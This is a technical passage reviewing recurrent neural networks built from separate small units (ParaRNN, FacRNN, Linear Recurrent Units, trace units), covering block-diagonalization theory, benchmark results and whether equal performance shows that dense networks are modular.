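The mixture $h_t$ is passed to the output and is not fed back to the units. By default each unit has two neurons, so a network of 128 neurons has 64 units and 256 recurrent weights, compared with 16,384 in a dense matrix. The units occupy separate neurons, so tanh cannot couple them, and each is a module in the strict sense. In a stack of layers this holds only within each layer, because every unit in the second layer receives input from all the units in the first.

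The argument for units of two neurons starts with a theorem about real matrices of even size and rank at least two. Any such matrix can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one that a real change of basis makes block-diagonal with $2 \times 2$ blocks. Matrices that can be block-diagonalized this way are dense in the set in the topological sense, which is unrelated to how many zeros a matrix has. Matrices that a real change of basis makes diagonal are not dense in this sense.

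The first half holds because almost every matrix has distinct eigenvalues. The complex ones come in pairs, which leaves an even number of real ones that can be grouped two to a block. For the second half, Cai and colleagues take a matrix with the eigenvalues $1+i$ and $1-i$. Eigenvalues change continuously with the entries, so every matrix close enough to this one also has complex eigenvalues, while a real diagonal matrix has only real ones.

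The theorem puts no limit on the condition number of the change of basis. For example, a four-unit delay line with a stray weight of one millionth from the last unit back to the first splits into two $2 \times 2$ blocks. But by Demmel's formula, the best basis for this split has a condition number of 1,000.

The second step is an approximation. Write $W = B\tilde{W}B^{-1}$ with $\tilde{W}$ block-diagonal, and move $B$ outside the nonlinearity:

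$$\begin{aligned} h_t &= \varphi\big(B(\tilde{W}B^{-1}h_{t-1} + B^{-1}Ux_t + B^{-1}b)\big) \\ &\approx B\,\varphi\big(\tilde{W}B^{-1}h_{t-1} + B^{-1}Ux_t + B^{-1}b\big). \end{aligned}$$

The two lines are equal if $\varphi$ is linear, but with tanh they generally differ, as they did in the four-neuron network. Cai and colleagues use the approximation only to motivate the design. They train ParaRNN from scratch, so its units do not come from any dense network's matrix.

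### Decay and oscillation in trained matrices

To see what dense networks learn, Cai and colleagues also sorted the Jordan blocks of trained recurrent matrices by type and size. A real eigenvalue in a block of size one gives first-order decay, and a single complex pair gives a first-order oscillation. Larger blocks correspond to higher orders.

In networks trained to forecast transformer temperatures and weather, every block was first-order. RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs trained on scrambled images of digits started from a random matrix, the identity matrix, or a mixture of higher-order blocks. In each case first-order blocks soon dominated, and oscillations outnumbered decays.

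Random matrices show the same pattern. Cai and colleagues prove that larger Jordan blocks almost never occur in them, and most eigenvalues of a large random matrix are complex. Going from the identity matrix, which has only real eigenvalues, to a matrix with mostly complex ones doesn't require learning either. Adding a small random matrix $\varepsilon G$ to the identity gives the eigenvalues $1 + \varepsilon\mu$, where $\mu$ runs through the eigenvalues of $G$, and most of these are complex.

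One of their simulations shows that the count can miss higher-order blocks. They generated data with a tanh network whose recurrent matrix had only higher-order blocks, then trained a second network on the data. The second network's weights approached those of the first, but most of the blocks counted were still first-order, because a tiny error splits a Jordan block into smaller ones, as a stray weight did in the earlier delay lines.

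A further problem for LSTMs and GRUs is that the count includes the matrices that control the gates. Flipping the sign of one coordinate of the state can change a gate matrix with rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ into one with rows $(0,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. This replaces two real eigenvalues with a complex pair without changing the network's behavior.

### Accuracy and speed

ParaRNN and its gated versions did about as well as the dense networks they replaced. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the dense network and then for the version with two-neuron units. The last row is a transformer with a recurrent memory. The blocks in its name are blocks of text, not blocks in a matrix.

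| Network | Digits, pixels scrambled | Colour images, pixel by pixel | Colour images followed by noise | Worm movements, 17,984 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 90.31 / 93.93 | 31.80 / 36.37 | – | 43.33 / 43.59 |
| LSTM | 94.20 / 94.10 | 66.35 / 66.40 | 56.71 / 57.07 | 42.82 / 43.59 |
| GRU | 94.44 / 94.67 | 70.61 / 70.06 | 52.90 / 53.40 | 42.82 / 43.33 |
| Block-Recurrent Transformer | 97.87 / 97.90 | 74.01 / 74.06 | 68.85 / 68.91 | 58.40 / 60.97 |

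The gains are clearest for the plain RNN on images. They may not come from the blocks, because ParaRNN also has a mixing stage that the dense network lacks. Cai and colleagues suggest that this stage may have helped. The worm data contain only 259 sequences, so differences of less than a point mean little.

In forecasting, ParaRNN had the lower error or tied in 27 of 32 comparisons, and the dense RNN did so in 7. The biggest gap was on one set of transformer data, where the mean squared error 168 hours ahead was 3.33 for ParaRNN and 4.60 for the dense RNN. On the weather data the two were almost equal. Another test was to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 500. The dense LSTM failed to learn this in two of ten runs, while the version with separate units learned it every time.

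The recurrent part of a dense network with $n$ neurons takes on the order of $n^2$ operations per time step. ParaRNN's units run in parallel, so in theory the time for this part depends on the size of one unit. In the 128-neuron example, that means 4 operations instead of 16,384. Mixing adds on the order of $n^2$ operations, but the network can mix the states of all time steps at once. The speedup is smaller on an actual graphics processor because it already handles the rows of a large matrix in parallel. Cai and colleagues found that the running time grew only in proportion to the size of the units.

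An unrelated system with the same name, *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), uses separate units to parallelise over time. It treats all the hidden states of a sequence as unknowns in one large system of equations. It starts with a guess for every state, then repeatedly corrects the guesses by solving a linear approximation of the equations. Each round of correction takes about $\log_2 L$ parallel steps for a sequence of length $L$, and three rounds were enough.

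Each correction multiplies Jacobians together. For a layer with $n$ neurons, each product would take on the order of $n^3$ operations if the Jacobians were dense. Danieli and colleagues therefore made the recurrent matrices of a GRU and an LSTM diagonal. The GRU layer becomes $n$ separate one-neuron GRUs, and later layers mix their outputs. The method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states one after another.

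With about 7 billion parameters, the GRU and LSTM language models reached perplexities of 9.19 and 9.16 (lower is better), compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2. The separate units also kept the ability to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A single layer learned to do this perfectly, whereas a Mamba-2 layer was right 51% of the time. But the experiments include no dense GRU or LSTM of the same size, so they cannot establish that the separate units match a dense network.

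### Groups of latent variables

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they fit a recurrent network to recorded activity. They often assume that the recurrent matrix has low rank, so that a few latent variables drive all the neurons. Any invertible mixture of the latent variables may fit equally well, so the individual variables have no clear meaning. In *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort the variables into groups and train the groups to be independent of one another.

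Their network, FacRNN, writes the recurrent matrix as $W = LR$, where $L$ has one column and $R$ one row for each latent variable. Leaving out noise and external input, the activity $h$ and the latent variables $z$ follow

$$z_t = R\,\varphi(h_{t-1}) + d, \qquad h_t = L z_t + c .$$

If $\varphi$ is linear, then $z_t = RL\,z_{t-1}$ plus a constant, and making the small matrix $RL$ block-diagonal separates the groups. Li and colleagues tested this version too. With a nonlinear $\varphi$ it fails, because each neuron can respond to a mixture of groups. FacRNN instead maximises

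$$\text{fit} - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_g q(z_g)\Big),$$

where the fit measures how well the model explains the recording and $q$ describes how often each combination of latent values occurs. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the groups are statistically independent and positive otherwise. Variables in the same group may depend on each other freely.

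Units can be statistically independent and still influence each other. If a delay line receives independent random numbers, its units hold different inputs at any moment, so they are statistically independent and the penalty is zero even if each unit forms its own group. Yet each unit determines the next unit's value one step later, so the delay line is a single module. Conversely, two separate modules that receive the same input may be strongly correlated, and the penalty would then push the model away from the correct grouping.

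Li and colleagues first tested FacRNN on 20 artificial neurons driven by two independent chaotic systems with three variables each. All the methods they compared explained roughly 85% of the variance in the activity and estimated the full connectivity about equally well, but they found different latent variables. The remaining dependence between groups was about 0.13 for FacRNN, close to the true value of 0.1, and about 0.86 for an ordinary low-rank network. FacRNN also recovered the original variables most accurately.

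Part of this advantage comes from sorting the variables into groups. Six latent variables can form two groups of three in only ten ways, and for some of the other methods the best of these groupings was as accurate as FacRNN's. But choosing the best grouping requires knowing the true variables. The number of groupings also rises quickly, and twelve variables can form six pairs in 10,395 ways.

The second test used recordings of 154 neurons in the motor cortex of a monkey reaching in eight directions. With two groups of two variables, one group tracked the hand's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.8. Two single variables reached an $R^2$ of 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for low-rank networks without groups. The match was best for horizontal and vertical axes and clearly worse for diagonal ones. The eight targets form the same pattern when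 rotated by 45 degrees, so their layout alone does not explain this preference.

The mouse data are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues imaged the cortex while puffing air onto the whiskers 30 times per second. When the model's twelve latent variables were divided into six pairs, the oscillation that followed the puffs appeared in a single pair, rather than in many variables as it did without groups. But the model reproduced the images equally well with one, two, three, four, six or twelve groups. Researchers have to choose the number and size of the groups in advance, and the quality of fit doesn't help them choose here.

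### Diagonal complex recurrences

In the limiting case, each unit holds one complex number, equivalent to two real numbers. Each step only rotates and rescales this number. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) calls these units independent recurrent modules. The Linear Recurrent Unit, introduced in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, is a layer of such units. The recurrence is linear, so feedforward networks between the layers supply the nonlinearity.

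Besides the faster training described earlier, the form makes stability easy to guarantee. Each eigenvalue has the form

$$\lambda = \exp(-e^{\nu} + i\theta),$$

whose absolute value is below 1 for every real $\nu$. The network can therefore start with eigenvalues very close to 1 in absolute value, which it needs for long memories, without growing out of control during training. The finished layer reached 94.2% on a task with sequences of 16,000 steps, compared with 96.4% for S4.

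Separate units also reduce the computation needed to learn while data arrive. Real-time recurrent learning carries forward the effect of every weight on every neuron, so the network doesn't have to store its past states. In a dense network with $n$ neurons, this takes on the order of $n^4$ operations per step, or 100 million for 100 neurons. If the units are separate, a recurrent weight affects only its own unit, and the number of operations grows in proportion to $n$.

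*Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* uses this saving to train agents that see only part of their surroundings. Its trace units replace each complex number with a real $2 \times 2$ rotation block. On simulated robots whose sensors omitted either positions or velocities, the trace units outperformed GRUs and Linear Recurrent Units in every environment when all three had about 24,000 recurrent parameters.

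Modules within a layer of linear units cannot influence each other, so the layer cannot perform order-dependent operations that need shared blocks larger than one complex number. Trace units with ReLU inside the recurrence are also no longer equivalent to a dense network, though they performed as well as the linear version or better.

The same study cites complex eigenvalues in trained networks as evidence that real diagonal matrices are too restrictive. A dense three-neuron network had a pair of complex eigenvalues at more than three quarters of its training steps. That is not far above chance, since a random Gaussian matrix of this size has such a pair about 65% of the time.

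### What equal performance implies

If a block network and a dense network are both linear, the dense matrix almost certainly splits into blocks, regardless of how well either network performs. Equal performance on the same task is therefore informative only when the networks are nonlinear, and even then, concluding from it that the dense matrix splits can be wrong.

A simulation by Cai and colleagues provides a counterexample. They generated data with a 128-neuron tanh network whose weights were independent Gaussian numbers. With probability one, such a weight matrix has no zeros and is invertible, so by the argument given earlier the network contains no modules. They then trained ParaRNNs with units of different sizes on the data. The error fell sharply when the units grew from one neuron to two, but hardly changed as they grew further, up to a single unit of 128 neurons. So 64 separate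 pairs fit the data about as well as a full dense network, even though the network that generated the data had no modules. However, the weights were large enough to drive most neurons into saturation, and all the trained networks may have missed the same part of the dynamics.

The general reason is that networks with different mechanisms can produce similar outputs. Cai and colleagues prove that deep ParaRNNs with ReLU can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of a fixed-length sequence, whether or not the function has separable parts. The guarantee has little practical use, since it requires more than $10^{61}$ neurons for one input per step and 128 steps. But it means that a large enough block network can perform well on every such task, so good performance alone cannot show which tasks dense networks solve with modules.

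Identical behaviour would be much stronger evidence than equal accuracy. By Albertini and Sontag's theorem, the behaviour of a generic tanh network without offsets determines its recurrent matrix up to a signed permutation. A single ParaRNN layer with a linear mixing matrix is such a network, and most of its recurrent matrix is zero, so a generic network whose matrix has no zeros cannot behave exactly like it. Even if the two reach the same accuracy, they must differ on some inputs, perhaps ones not in the test.

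A close fit to recorded activity does not determine how separate the groups are. When Li and colleagues raised the penalty $\beta$ from 1 to 200 on the monkey data, the dependence between groups fell by a factor of 75, while the log-likelihood of the recording changed only from 380.0 to 379.4, about as much as it varied between runs.

Scores also depend on how easily a network trains. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* reports three versions of a diagonal layer on Pathfinder, a long-sequence task. When training adjusted the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvalues directly, the network did no better than guessing. Adjusting their size and angle instead gave 65.4%, and also keeping the size below 1 gave 93.5%. All three versions have the same separate units, so poor results from a block network could reflect difficulty in training and would not prove that a dense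 network lacks modules.

A better test would compare the internal workings of the two networks. A researcher could train the block network to reproduce the dense network's hidden states, up to a fixed mixing matrix. The researcher could then delete one unit from the block network and the matching component from the dense network's state. The blocks would describe how the dense network works, at least approximately, if both networks made the same new errors on unseen inputs and random groupings of the units predicted those errors less well.
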